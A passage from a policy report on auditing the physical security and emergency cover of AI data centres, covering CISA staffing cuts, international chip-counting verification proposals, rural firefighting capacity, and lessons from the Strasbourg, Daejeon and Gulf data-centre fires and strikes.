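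In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that came close to being a physical security rule. It restricted where companies could store model weights and set safeguards for the data centres that held them. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe the rule as effectively dead in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*.

### Federal advisers who visit on request

American sites can still ask the federal government for a visit. CISA employs protective security advisers around the country who, according to its *Security Advisors*, specialize in protecting infrastructure and reducing its vulnerabilities, and also advise state and local officials. Other field staff deal with cybersecurity and emergency communications.

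The advisers' assessments are among the closest things to a coverage audit that now exist. They examine a site's vulnerabilities, the services it depends on, gaps in capability and the consequences of disruption. But CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Assessments* describes them as voluntary and nonregulatory, and CISA offers them at the request of owners or of state and local officials. An adviser has no power to inspect an AI site against the owner's wishes or to make the owner act on the findings.

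CISA doesn't seem to publish how many protective security advisers it has. DHS's *Protective Security Advisors* page gives a total of 93 advisers and regional directors in December 2010. If each of them completed 20 assessments a year, a hypothetical rate, they would complete 1,860 a year across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The chemical sector alone had about 45,000 facilities in 2023.

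Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reports that a bill for the 2026 fiscal year gave CISA about $2.6 billion, some $300 million less than before, but set aside $20 million for critical hires. The bill divided the hiring money evenly among five programmes, including the one for security advisers. That programme's $4 million would pay for about 20 people if each cost $200,000. Appropriators also told CISA not to cut staff so far that it couldn't carry out its legal duties, according to CyberScoop. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* lists the department's spending act for that year as law.

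The White House's request for 2027 would remove 71 field advisers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the official reason is to save money by consolidating "redundant security advisors" and programmes. Congress can reject the request. Subtracting the 71 posts from the 93 would not show how many advisers would remain, because the 71 may include cybersecurity advisers and the 93 is 16 years out of date.

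In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asked GAO to examine the effects of CISA's staff losses, writing that little was known about how they had affected the agency's services. Weeks later, Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reported the end of six free assessment programmes. These covered cybersecurity, so their closure doesn't mean that physical visits have stopped. Alger quotes a security executive as saying that CISA had begun offering 329 critical jobs, but that by late August it was unclear how many people had started.

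An auditor can test whether CISA's advisers are available in practice by requesting an assessment and recording how long CISA takes to send someone. An organisation chart may show an adviser for the region even if the post is vacant or the adviser has a year's backlog.

### How the chemical inspections ended

Voluntary visits and compulsory inspections both need staff, but voluntary visits also need the owner's consent, and compulsory inspections need a law that stays in force. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US programme begun in 2007, were meant to keep terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. By 2023 the government had designated about 3,200 of the 45,000 US chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the quantity and concentration of the chemicals they held. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards. CISA's inspectors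 were to visit every two years and could order owners to correct faults.

The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023 despite support from both parties and from industry. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Since 28 July 2023, CISA has been unable to inspect sites under the programme, require them to report their chemicals or make them follow their security plans, according to a notice in its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*.

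GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that CISA still had 214 people available for chemical security in September 2024, more than a year after the inspection programme lapsed. A year later it had 52, a quarter of the authorised number. CISA had expanded ChemLock, a voluntary programme, to replace some of the lost services, but then stopped most of the programme's on-site assessments because it was short of staff. The White House's 2027 budget request would abolish the 223 posts still assigned to the old inspection programme.

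Renewing the law now wouldn't bring back the inspections by itself. Visiting 3,200 sites every two years means 1,600 inspections a year, or about seven for each of the 214 staff. With 52 staff, it would be about 31 each. Inspectors would each have to do more than that, because many of these staff did other work, such as analysing intelligence.

CISA has also lost the means to collect the information it used to identify high-risk sites, so it can't keep its list current as new ones appear. It no longer keeps its inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review, and GAO judged the data too unreliable to use. Auditors therefore have no good baseline for judging whether security has worsened since 2023. CISA itself had not assessed the effect by June 2026, though its officials told GAO that inspections had found incomplete or unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks.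 The officials gave these examples without counts, so the examples show that inspections found real faults but not how common those faults were.

Private owners can't replace some of the protection the programme provided. It had continuously checked about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. The checks cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person. GAO recommended that CISA find a voluntary way to resume them, but CISA disagreed. AI companies would face the same limit if they wanted to use information that only governments hold to screen staff for links to foreign intelligence services.

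The loss of inspectors can also slow the response to an emergency. One chemical company told GAO about an illegal campfire outside its site that spread to the perimeter fence. Its contact at CISA quickly brought together the police, the fire department, a hazardous-materials team, social services and the railway company next door. The company said it wouldn't have known whom to call. All six companies and three trade associations GAO spoke to said owners no longer knew whom to contact at CISA, though such a small group may not be typical.

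### When several companies share a building

Inspections are harder to arrange in a colocation building because no single company controls everything in it. Shah and Feldman report that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity, so most of these buildings must be fairly small.

Feldman and Shah, a former Commerce Department official, warn that an American company could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant in a shared data center. Landlords rarely advertise who else rents space. Machines need constant replacement, and short-term local contractors often do the work. Someone with regular access could hide a listening device near another tenant's rack or swap a part for one that sends information elsewhere. Keycard doors and cameras give limited protection against a person with a valid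 reason to be there.

The article doesn't cite a case in which a neighbour stole model weights this way, so it argues only that a neighbour would have the opportunity. This applies less to the largest training clusters, which usually fill a whole building, than to rented machines that run finished models. But moving away from a suspicious neighbour may be difficult because, according to Shah and Feldman, vacancy rates have been close to zero for three years.

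Compliance audits can miss a gap between the landlord's security and the tenant's. The landlord's SOC 2 report may cover the outer doors, cameras and power supply, and list the controls tenants must provide. The tenant's report may cover its locked area and exclude the services it buys from the landlord. At Birch, the invented colocation building from the first section, both reports could be accurate even though the landlord's guards are not allowed into the room that holds the weights. To find that gap, an auditor has to read both reports together and ask who would open that room at night.

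Shah and Feldman propose baseline standards for data centres that house sensitive AI projects, covering access, staff screening and checks on hardware entering the building. They also think companies handling frontier models should, at a minimum, know who their neighbours are. A tenant could ask for this information in its lease, along with notice before a new neighbour moves in. American regulators have no jurisdiction over buildings abroad, so a contract may be the only practical way to get the information there.

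### Counting chips across borders

Researchers have also proposed inspections by foreign governments or an international agency. These would mainly check compliance with an agreement on AI development, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, rather than fire cover and guards.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple inspection scheme. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to detect whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if countries granted access, whereas most of the other verification methods in the paper need years of research.

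Counting declared chips doesn't reveal undeclared ones, and Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find. They therefore want inspectors to follow chips from the few factories that make them. Smuggling would make the whole count unreliable.

Larch, a site invented for illustration, has 100,800 chips in 1,400 racks of 72, and one inspector can check a rack in five minutes. Four inspectors working six hours a day in the halls would need about five days to check every rack, or about half a day to check a random sample of 150. If chips were missing from 28 racks, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those racks. If they were missing from only one rack, the chance would be 11 per cent. A sample is therefore enough to detect a large diversion, but detecting a small one requires a full count or reliable cameras.

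The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on how widely the chips are spread. Carrying out four full counts a year at each of 30 sites like Larch would take 28 inspectors, assuming that every visit adds two days of travel per person and that each inspector can spend 120 days a year on this work. If the same number of chips were spread over 600 sites of 5,000 chips each, and a pair of inspectors took a day to count each site, the work would take 120 inspectors. Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement may have to cover sites this small, because developers can increasingly train one model across many data centres.

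Besides counting chips, inspectors could check that they comply with a proposed limit on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to everything else. They could still run a model that answers questions in text but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could verify it without seeing the developer's code. But inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring.

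Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay would limit how far the chip could be from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,000 km of the server. This would reveal much less about the site than an inspector's visit. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

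Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how institutions for inspecting AI data centres might develop. National regulators would first receive reports on how companies use large data centres, then inspect the sites to confirm the reports and check for chip tampering. Later, an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the national systems. Trial inspections are the last of the five phases. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take years or decades. Countries would have a reason to join because their access to advanced chips would depend on joining.

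Belfield considers this practical because frontier training needs expensive, visible buildings and involves only five to ten of the biggest companies. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers could spread training across many small sites or needed far less computing power. Scher and Thiergart already treat distributed training as a serious problem.

An international inspectorate could indirectly help a coverage audit, because its register of chips would include sites that satellite images miss. However, governments would probably keep the register secret. The inspectors would also need different training to assess a battery room or a guard force.

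### The arguments over access

The main argument for inspection is that an owner has reasons to overlook its own weaknesses. A company under pressure to finish a training run may postpone an expensive repair, and a security manager may not want to report a failed alarm to the board. An outside inspector has less to lose by reporting either problem. Companies may speak more freely to voluntary advisers, who can't punish them. Chemical companies told GAO that long relationships with their CISA contacts had let them discuss weaknesses without fear of sanctions. But the owners who invite such advisers may be the ones who already take security seriously.

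Inspectors cost little compared with a training site, but interrupting the site's work can be expensive. Damson, the invented 900 MW site from an earlier section, cost about $34 billion. If its equipment lasts five years, each idle day wastes almost $19 million. Inspectors can count racks and test doors while the machines run, but opening equipment to look for hidden devices may require a shutdown. It makes sense to do that work in stages or during planned maintenance.

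Confidentiality is a harder problem because an attacker could use a good inspection report to find a site's weaknesses. The government could keep the full report on an isolated system and publish only how many sites it inspected and how many faults owners corrected. But a fire chief and crew need some of the details to prepare for an emergency.

Each inspector is another person with access to the building, which is the concern Shah and Feldman raise about contractors. If the inspectors are foreign, the host may fear that their cameras contain spying devices, and the inspectors may fear that the host has altered any camera it supplies. Both sides could examine the equipment before use and keep it under joint seal, though a capable intelligence service might still defeat these checks.

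Inspectors can check much of what matters for fire cover without access to the model weights. They can test the hydrants, drive the route from the gate and examine the battery rooms and generator yard without entering a server hall. Inside the halls, escorted inspectors can check alarms and exits without connecting anything to a machine. An operator can't reasonably cite the need to protect model weights as grounds for refusing even an inspection outside the server halls.

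## What local fire and police services report

Developers plan to build most new American data centres in rural areas, where volunteers usually provide the fire service. An article published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, puts the rural share of new sites at 67 per cent. The figure appears to come from the Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), which analysed an industry database called Data Center Map. *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, credits Pew with the same figure and adds that developers now choose sites mainly for available power.

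Pew gave equal weight to sites of every kind and size, from small server buildings to gigawatt campuses. The planned sites include "land banked" projects, some of which may never become data centres. In February 2026 the database held 1,556 planned sites and 3,068 operating ones, and only 13 per cent of the operating sites were rural. Even if developers finished every project, about 31 per cent of all sites would be rural. Pew used the Census Bureau's definition of rural, which can include a field just beyond a suburb with a full-time fire station nearby. The 39 per cent of planned sites in counties with no data centre yet may matter more to an auditor, because local crews there have probably never fought a data-centre fire.

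### How many firefighters can turn out

The Wisconsin Office of Rural Health (2025) surveyed fire chiefs and received answers from 418, representing 52 per cent of the state's departments. An official from the office said in RFD-TV's *Do rural communities have adequate firefighter resources?* that just under half of departments lacked the personnel to send four people and an engine to a fire.

The survey itself supports a weaker claim. A copy appears in a filing by Smith (2025), a lawyer for the city of La Crosse, who used it to argue that a neighbouring town's volunteer department would become unsustainable. Of the departments that replied, 49 per cent had answered a building alarm with fewer than four firefighters, not counting the chief, at least once in 12 months. A department that fell short once counts the same as one that always does. If every department answered 13 building alarms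 a year and had a 95 per cent chance of sending at least four firefighters to each, about 49 per cent would still fall short at least once. Because some departments didn't reply, the true share for the whole state could be anywhere from 25 to 73 per cent.

Among rural departments, 85 per cent rely entirely on volunteers, compared with 7 per cent of urban ones. One chief reported that the first engine takes nine minutes on average to leave the station. With that turnout time, the crew at Hazel, the invented site from the section on response times, would reach the fire after more than 24 minutes instead of 17. Another chief had told the local authorities that he couldn't guarantee any firefighters between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., because none of his members worked locally. The two chiefs' comments don't show how common either problem is.

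The evidence from North Dakota is thinner. Melin and Vetter, who work for state agencies, argue for new legislation in a white paper that gives no sample size or method and quotes unnamed fire officials. Their most useful finding for an auditor, and one that is easy to check, is that North Dakota sets no mandatory minimum training for firefighters. An auditor can therefore learn little from a head count there about what a crew can do.

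In Ohio, the number of active volunteer certifications has fallen by nearly 15 per cent since January 2020, while calls to volunteer departments have risen by 23 per cent, according to WVXU's *‘If we don’t do it, who’s going to?’* (2026). If both figures covered the same departments, calls per volunteer would have risen by about 45 per cent. WVXU's *Ohio's volunteer firefighters often face bigger fires with less training* (2026) reports a state task force's finding that new volunteers may get only 15 per cent of the training an average paid firefighter gets. Wisconsin has had a smaller decline, losing 5.5 per cent of its volunteer positions since 2020, according to the Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Fire, EMS Providers in Wisconsin Adapt to Fewer Volunteers, More 911 Calls* (2026).

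Call records are better evidence than opinions about staffing. One Indiana department with 12 volunteers missed 410 of its 994 calls in 2025, about 41 per cent (WFIU/WTIU News, *Brown County volunteer fire departments stretched thin amid spike in call volume*, 2026). Dispatchers passed the missed calls to neighbouring departments, which may have answered them. But if a training site needed three crews, and each independently missed calls at this rate, it would get all three only about 20 per cent of the time.

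Few surveys cover data centres directly. In one by the Center for Public Safety Excellence, which accredits fire departments, 68 per cent of the chiefs surveyed expected data centres to change their planning, according to FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026). For a survey earlier in 2026, the Center questioned chiefs of accredited departments and chiefs who held its professional credential, according to ICMA's *CPSE Center for Innovation Strategic Scan 3*. If it chose the chiefs the same way this time, we can infer little from the result about small volunteer departments.

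### Four local cases

Abbott, a Texas town of about 470 people, could soon have two data centres. Its fire department has 20 volunteers and would need more than $1 million to be able to fight a fire at one of them, according to the local television station KXXV. The department's president, Addilee Strickland, said it would need at least two ladder trucks but had nowhere to keep one. For now, it could get them only from the nearby towns of West or Hillsboro. KXXV doesn't break down the $1 million, and the sum looks low. A fire official in North Dakota told Melin and Vetter that a single new pumper, a more basic fire engine, would cost $1.7 million. The Abbott department had not heard whether the developers would contribute.

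The second case concerns a power plant beside an Amazon data centre in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio. The plant will have 228 gas-powered fuel cells that produce 73 MW in total. Staver reports in *'Trade secrets' limit Ohio first responders' access to Amazon data center power plant* that the local fire chief, David Baird of Norwich Township, had not been able to see or help write the emergency response plans. An employee of the utility, American Electric Power (AEP), did bring paper copies of plans for the plant to a meeting, but Baird and a township trustee said they had 20 minutes to read them and couldn't make copies, because the plans contained trade secrets.

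AEP didn't answer Staver's questions about that meeting, but said it had met local officials several times and would give firefighters safety training and emergency information as its regulatory approval required. The plant was not yet operating, so the chief may still receive what he needs before it opens, but by then it will be expensive to move a hydrant or a gate. Baird would normally have advised on both during local approval, but a 2025 state law gave a state board the power to approve private power projects above 50 MW. Developers have since proposed or won approval for about 2,000 MW of such projects in Ohio, so other chiefs may face the same problem.

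Wilkins's *First Responders Are Being Overwhelmed by Data Center Fires* cites a Columbus Dispatch report that crews answered 84 emergencies in about four years at the two Amazon data centres in Jerome Township, also near Columbus, and sometimes waited up to an hour at the gate. Despite the title, the 84 calls were not all for fires. They average about 21 a year, which would add only 2 per cent to the workload of the Indiana department with 994 calls.

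One of those calls took far more effort than the average call. In April 2025 a heating and cooling unit caught fire in a building still under construction, and five people suffered smoke inhalation, Meddles reported at the time (*Workers take in smoke in Amazon site fire*, 2025). Crews from ten other departments helped, and responders stayed for 36 hours (Meddles, *Data sinners*, 2025). The estimated loss was $50 million. Meddles also reports access problems, delays and several safety violations, which supports the complaint about the gate but not the one-hour figure. If Hazel's crew had to wait an hour at the gate instead of three minutes, they would take almost 74 minutes to reach the fire.

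In the last case, Baird told the Dispatch that data centres had diverted some $2 million in tax revenue from Norwich Township's emergency services since about 2015, according to Wilkins. That would be around $200,000 a year. The township lost this money only if the data centres would have come without tax breaks. Either way, Hilliard decides on economic development while the township provides the fire service, so Hilliard can attract a data centre without having to provide firefighters for it.

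### What makes these fires difficult

Data-centre fires are rare. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in North America, but its crews had faced no serious data-centre fires by March 2025. Jasen Dodson, a Loudoun County firefighter who helped write the region's response manual, told the IAFF that most of the fires were small and electrical. But he expected battery incidents to become more frequent until engineers remove the hazard.

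Lithium-ion batteries keep the machines running during a power cut, and a large site may have thousands or millions of them. When one cell fails, it can heat its neighbours until they fail too, and the gas they release can explode. After putting out the flames, crews may still have to watch for hours in case the heat inside restarts the fire. Before they enter, crews need to know where the batteries are and how the building vents gas.

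Cutting off the electricity is harder than in an ordinary building. If firefighters disconnect the grid supply, the batteries take over and the generators start, as designed. A site with its own power plant has another source. Baird pointed out that his crews would need to find the fuel cells' safety shut-offs even for a medical call, such as a cardiac arrest beside a fuel cell. An operator's engineer can help if one is on duty and can reach the crew.

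The halls are so large that a crew can use up much of its air supply on the way in and out. Dodson also lists radio problems. A commander who can't reach a crew by radio may have to withdraw it. Security staff who escort firefighters can keep them from getting lost, but each escort is another person to keep safe.

Water damages expensive electronics, so many operators suppress fires with gas or install pre-action sprinklers, which keep water out of the pipes until a detector senses a fire. If these systems fail, the fire service needs a lot of water. Strickland put the basic flow for an industrial fire at 2,000 gallons a minute. At that rate, Abbott's 3,000-gallon tanker would be empty in 90 seconds, and an hour of firefighting would take 40 loads. One of her volunteers called this physically impossible, and he is probably right unless the site has hydrants or a large tank.

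Herald-Star's *Green lights stop signs in Ohio* (2025) says that data centres generally place less demand on police and fire departments because they have few staff. This is plausible for everyday calls, but a serious fire can need many crews even in an empty building, and construction brings large numbers of workers to a site before its permanent fire protection is complete.

### Police and the company's plan

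Police departments have published less about data centres than fire services have. In October 2026, Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argued that a company's security plan is not a public response plan. The company's plan can specify what its guards and engineers will do, but it doesn't settle how police, firefighters, medical crews and dispatchers will work together. The local police may have only a handful of officers available, even if the company operates in several states.

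The article describes an exercise in which a site receives a credible threat and suffers an unexplained outage at the same time. Police have to assess the threat while firefighters look for hazards, federal agencies may want to know whether other sites are affected, and the operator wants to restore service. At a site like Damson, the invented training site where an idle day costs almost $19 million, managers would want to restart machines quickly, but detectives might want to examine them first. Someone has to decide the order of these tasks, preferably before an emergency.

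Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, suggested several tests in the article. He set no pass marks, but an auditor could make each test measurable.

| Chapman's test | What an auditor could record |
|---|---|
| Can dispatchers reach the right person at 2 a.m.? | Minutes until someone with authority over the site answers |
| Does emergency access work? | Minutes from the gate to the right building, with no advance notice to the guards |
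| Can the site restore service while police preserve evidence? | Who made the decision, how long it took, and which machines staff touched first |
| Can agencies communicate if their normal systems fail? | Whether each agency received a test message by another route |
| Has someone taken charge of each fault? | A named person, a deadline, and the result of a second test |

Many of these tests cost little and need no access to the server halls. As with staged attacks, one success is weak evidence, so an auditor should repeat the night-time call on several random dates. Chapman similarly says that a planning meeting is a beginning but does not prove readiness.

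His tests measure coordination, so a site could pass them all with only two police officers on duty in the county. They also don't give anyone new legal powers. The article notes that using a drone to look at a site is legally different from acting against a hostile drone, and urges agencies to settle what they are allowed to do before they buy equipment. It also asks operators to support training, exercises and equipment. The police would benefit from that support as well as the sites, but the article's questions are still useful, and most operators could answer them in an afternoon.

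### Comparing the remedies

Joint pre-incident plans are the cheapest remedy. Dodson advises crews to tour each building, meet its engineers, and find out which tools and suppression systems are there. In Red Oak, Texas, the fire department appointed someone to handle preparations before the first large data centres opened. These plans can reduce delays at the gate and inside the building, but they don't add firefighters. The IAFF promotes such plans, and its members benefit from better preparation and more training.

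Operators' main objection is that a plan can reveal commercial or security secrets. WVXU's *Wilmington planning commission tables vote on $4B Amazon data center* (2026) reports that Amazon's representatives gave a similar answer when a city official in Wilmington, Ohio, asked about cooling and pollution. As a compromise, Baird and the township trustee proposed that the law require companies to share detailed site plans with first responders but exempt the plans from public records requests. The exemption would address disclosure to competitors. A company might still worry about leaks, but crews need a plan they can open on the way to a fire, and 20 minutes with a paper copy doesn't give them that.

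Mutual aid lets small towns share expensive equipment, such as ladder trucks, that few of them need every day. But neighbouring departments are often short of people at the same hours. In Wisconsin, 43 per cent of departments had covered a fire call in the past year because a neighbour couldn't staff its main engine. Smith's filing also includes a 2021 study by the Wisconsin Policy Forum, in which some chiefs said they had refused requests for help more often because of their own shortages. During the long fire in Jerome Township, the ten departments that helped each had fewer crews at home. Departments also need to agree on who pays, a question that Melin and Vetter found unsettled in North Dakota.

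Developers could pay for a new fire station, but if they leave the wages to a small town, the harder part of the problem remains. Keeping four firefighters on duty around the clock takes 14 people if each works 48 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At a hypothetical $100,000 each, they would cost $1.4 million a year, about seven times the annual revenue that Baird said his township had missed. Damson's owner would lose the same sum in less than two hours of idle time.

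Under Wilmington's draft agreement with Amazon, the company would pay up to $36.5 million for water and sewer works and $3 million for roads, according to Shakur in *Wilmington considers water, sewer deal for Amazon data center campus*. These two amounts use up the general cap on Amazon's contribution, leaving nothing under it for a fire station or crew. The works include a million-gallon water tower. If full and available only for firefighting, it could supply Strickland's 2,000 gallons a minute for more than eight hours. But the campus could also use 600,000 gallons a day for cooling, so the agreement would need to reserve some of the water for fires. The city would have to maintain the tower and eventually replace it.

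Taxes could pay for firefighters too. Adams County, Ohio, tells residents on a website about Amazon that data-centre taxes help to fund fire departments. But in Jerome Township, each Amazon site has a ten-year exemption from property tax, according to Wilkins. Tax rules can also prevent towns from hiring firefighters even when they want to. A 2021 Wisconsin Policy Forum study found that some communities would have to hold a referendum before paying for more full-time crews, because the cost would push them over the state's property tax limits.

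A private fire service can station trained crews on site, where they aren't delayed at the gate and can learn the building. BriefGlance's *Arizona's Tech Boom Ignites a New Fire Frontier* promotes one such company, Rural Metro, to developers in Pinal County, Arizona. The article reads as marketing and offers no evidence of how fast or how well the company's crews respond to data-centre fires. An auditor should check the company's night staffing, training and agreement with the public fire service. A small private crew would still need outside help with a large fire, and it couldn't return that help unless its contract allowed it to leave the site.

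Local governments have the most bargaining power before they approve a project, and some have the staff to use it. In Goodyear, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, the fire marshal's office reviews data-centre designs, issues permits and oversees inspections, according to NFPA's *The Data Center Boom* (2026). Elsewhere, fire cover can be overlooked. In the National Association of Counties' guide for officials deciding on data centres, the zoning advice covers setbacks, noise, architecture, power and water, but has no separate heading for fire or police response.

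### Whose experience reaches the news

Three of the four local cases come from two fire chiefs in the Columbus suburbs and involve Amazon sites. The fourth comes from a town whose data centres had not opened. None of them shows a rural volunteer department fighting a fire at a working AI training site, which is the most worrying situation given the siting figures.

A named chief is a good source on whether a crew waited at a gate, whether the department owns a ladder truck, or whether an operator shared its plans. An auditor can check these statements against dispatch records and an equipment list. Chiefs are less reliable on what a fire would do to a building they have never entered, and they have budgets to defend. Jerome Township's trustees also had other reasons for their nine-month ban on new data centres. One told WYSU (2025) that she wanted to prioritise "higher-value development"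 because data centres brought few jobs and a low return.

News reports over-represent places with complaints because a routine visit to a well-run site isn't newsworthy. Suppose 10 of 100 departments near data centres have serious trouble with access. If reporters write about eight of those ten and four of the other 90, two thirds of the stories will describe trouble that only a tenth of departments have. A lack of complaints can also make trouble seem rarer than it is. A chief may not complain because the site is well run, but also because the first emergency hasn't happened yet or because the mayor wants the project.

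Experience with data centres seems to change local leaders' opinions. Meddles (2026) reports in *Preparing for the data dump* that when Jerome Township's chief warned other townships that more data centres could overwhelm medical crews, leaders who already had data centres reacted differently from those who didn't. To learn which group is closer to the truth, an auditor would have to start from a list of sites and ask every department that serves one the same questions, including departments that have never appeared in a newspaper. The most useful questions would be about numbers that departments already keep: calls to the site, minutes spent at the gate, and firefighters who turned out.

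## What fires and attacks at data centres have shown

Few fire chiefs have fought a large fire in a working data centre, so the best evidence comes from past fires and attacks. Fires in Strasbourg in 2021 and in Daejeon, South Korea, in 2025 led to official investigations, and in 2026 drones hit data centres in two wars. As far as outsiders know, none of these buildings was a frontier AI training site, although two in Russia housed machines that trained less advanced models.

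### Strasbourg, 2021

Early on 10 March 2021, batteries and an inverter that kept servers running during power cuts caught fire almost simultaneously on the ground floor of SBG2, a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud. The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in a neighbouring building, according to *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's bureau for investigating industrial accidents. Nobody was injured, but about 3.6 million websites went offline. BEA-RI didn't establish a cause. Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* points to high moisture readings near one inverter in the hour before the fire.

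A guard and two technicians were on duty. The table combines the bureau's times with details from BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*, which draws on the same investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The guard receives a fire alarm |
| 00:37 | The guard finds thick black smoke in a power room |
| 00:42 | The guard calls the fire service |
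| 00:59 | The first crews arrive |
| 01:13 | Backup power to SBG2 goes off |
| 01:28 | Backup power to the other buildings goes off |
| 01:42 | The fire has spread across the first floor |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

BEA-RI describes the crews' arrival as quick, although it took 17 minutes, more than twice the seven or so that NFPA's American targets allow for call handling, turnout and travel. The crews found electric arcs more than a metre long around the power room's outer door, according to the local fire service, as reported in TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*. The building had no device for cutting off the electricity, and the utility's technicians took two hours to do it. Crews held back from using large amounts of water until the electrical danger was under control. A closer fire station might have saved ten minutes of travel, but the crews would still have had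 to wait for the power to go off.

The OVHcloud fire also needed far more firefighters than a typical response plan provides. The emergency services sent 115 firefighters and 44 vehicles, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Fire destroys OVHcloud's SBG2 data center*, while NFPA's figure for the first response to a high-rise fire is 42 firefighters.

Water was also short. BEA-RI counted one public hydrant serving the area. OVH (2022) replied that there were two, about 150 metres apart, and that the building permit required each to supply 60 cubic metres an hour while both were in use. The company didn't know whether crews had used the second one. Even at that rate, the two hydrants together would have supplied only about a quarter of the 2,000 gallons a minute that the fire department in Abbott, Texas, regards as basic for an industrial fire. Crews controlled the Strasbourg fire only after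 the grid electricity was off and a fire boat had joined them.

A fire destroyed OVHcloud's SBG2 data centre in Strasbourg. The company at first expected to restore power to the surviving buildings within five to nine days, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Fire Has Destroyed OVH’s Strasbourg Data Center (SBG2)*.

A compliance audit before the fire might have found little wrong. The power rooms had fire detectors but no automatic extinguishing system, and OVH points out that no rule required one. The approved body that checked the building made no comment on the hydrants, which OVH takes as a sign that they met the permit's requirement. That is weak evidence, since nobody seems to have a record of the flow with both hydrants open. A coverage audit would have required opening both hydrants together and timing how long it took to make the building electrically safe. The timing drill could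 stop short of cutting the power, because cutting it would take customers offline.

OVHcloud has since installed a 120 cubic metre water tank at Strasbourg, which would last about 16 minutes at Abbott's rate. It also invited local fire services to inspect all its sites within four months, and decided to fit automatic extinguishing at every site that lacked it. SBG2's cooling system let in outside air, which probably helped the fire spread, so the company stopped building data centres with that design. It is fitting vents with fire-resistant shutters that close when a detector senses a fire.

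### Daejeon, 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs data centres for the government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire on the fifth floor of its Daejeon site while contractors were preparing to move the batteries to the basement, away from the servers. One worker was burned. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and shutting down the rest of the site brought the total offline to 647, which officials later revised to 709.

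Firefighters at first used gas rather than large amounts of water, which could have ruined the servers. They took about 22 hours to put the fire out completely, then submerged batteries in tanks of water to stop them from reigniting. Police concluded that the workers had started the job without properly disconnecting the power.

The government took about three months to restore all the systems. It could not recover 858 terabytes of civil servants' files on a shared drive, because it had no backup copy elsewhere.

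An auditor who visited a month before the fire would probably have objected to keeping the batteries beside the servers, and then learned that the agency was about to move them. The audit might have recorded the hazard as nearly solved, even though moving the batteries was the most dangerous step. The fire at Amazon's Jerome Township site in Ohio also began during building work. An auditor should therefore ask what work is planned for the coming months, who will confirm that the power is off, and whether the fire service knows the date. The missing backup would have been easier to find, because the auditor could have asked the agency to restore one file from a copy in another city.

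### Amazon's sites in the Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* quotes Amazon as saying the fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while fighting the fire.

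Amazon said of the first attacks, in a statement quoted in Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, that drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Some later accounts don't distinguish direct hits from damage caused by a nearby strike. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts strikes on two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the Modern War Institute also counts three. The distinction is useful to an auditor because it shows that a building can stop working without being hit directly.

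The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut their power, and in some cases firefighting added water damage. Two days after the first strike, AWS reported progress in the UAE (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). But drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again on 23 March, although Amazon did not immediately confirm a direct hit (The Tribune, *Drone activity disrupts Amazon's Bahrain cloud region amid Middle East Conflict*). In April, Amazon's Bahrain region went completely offline. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*), but this claim comes only from Iran.

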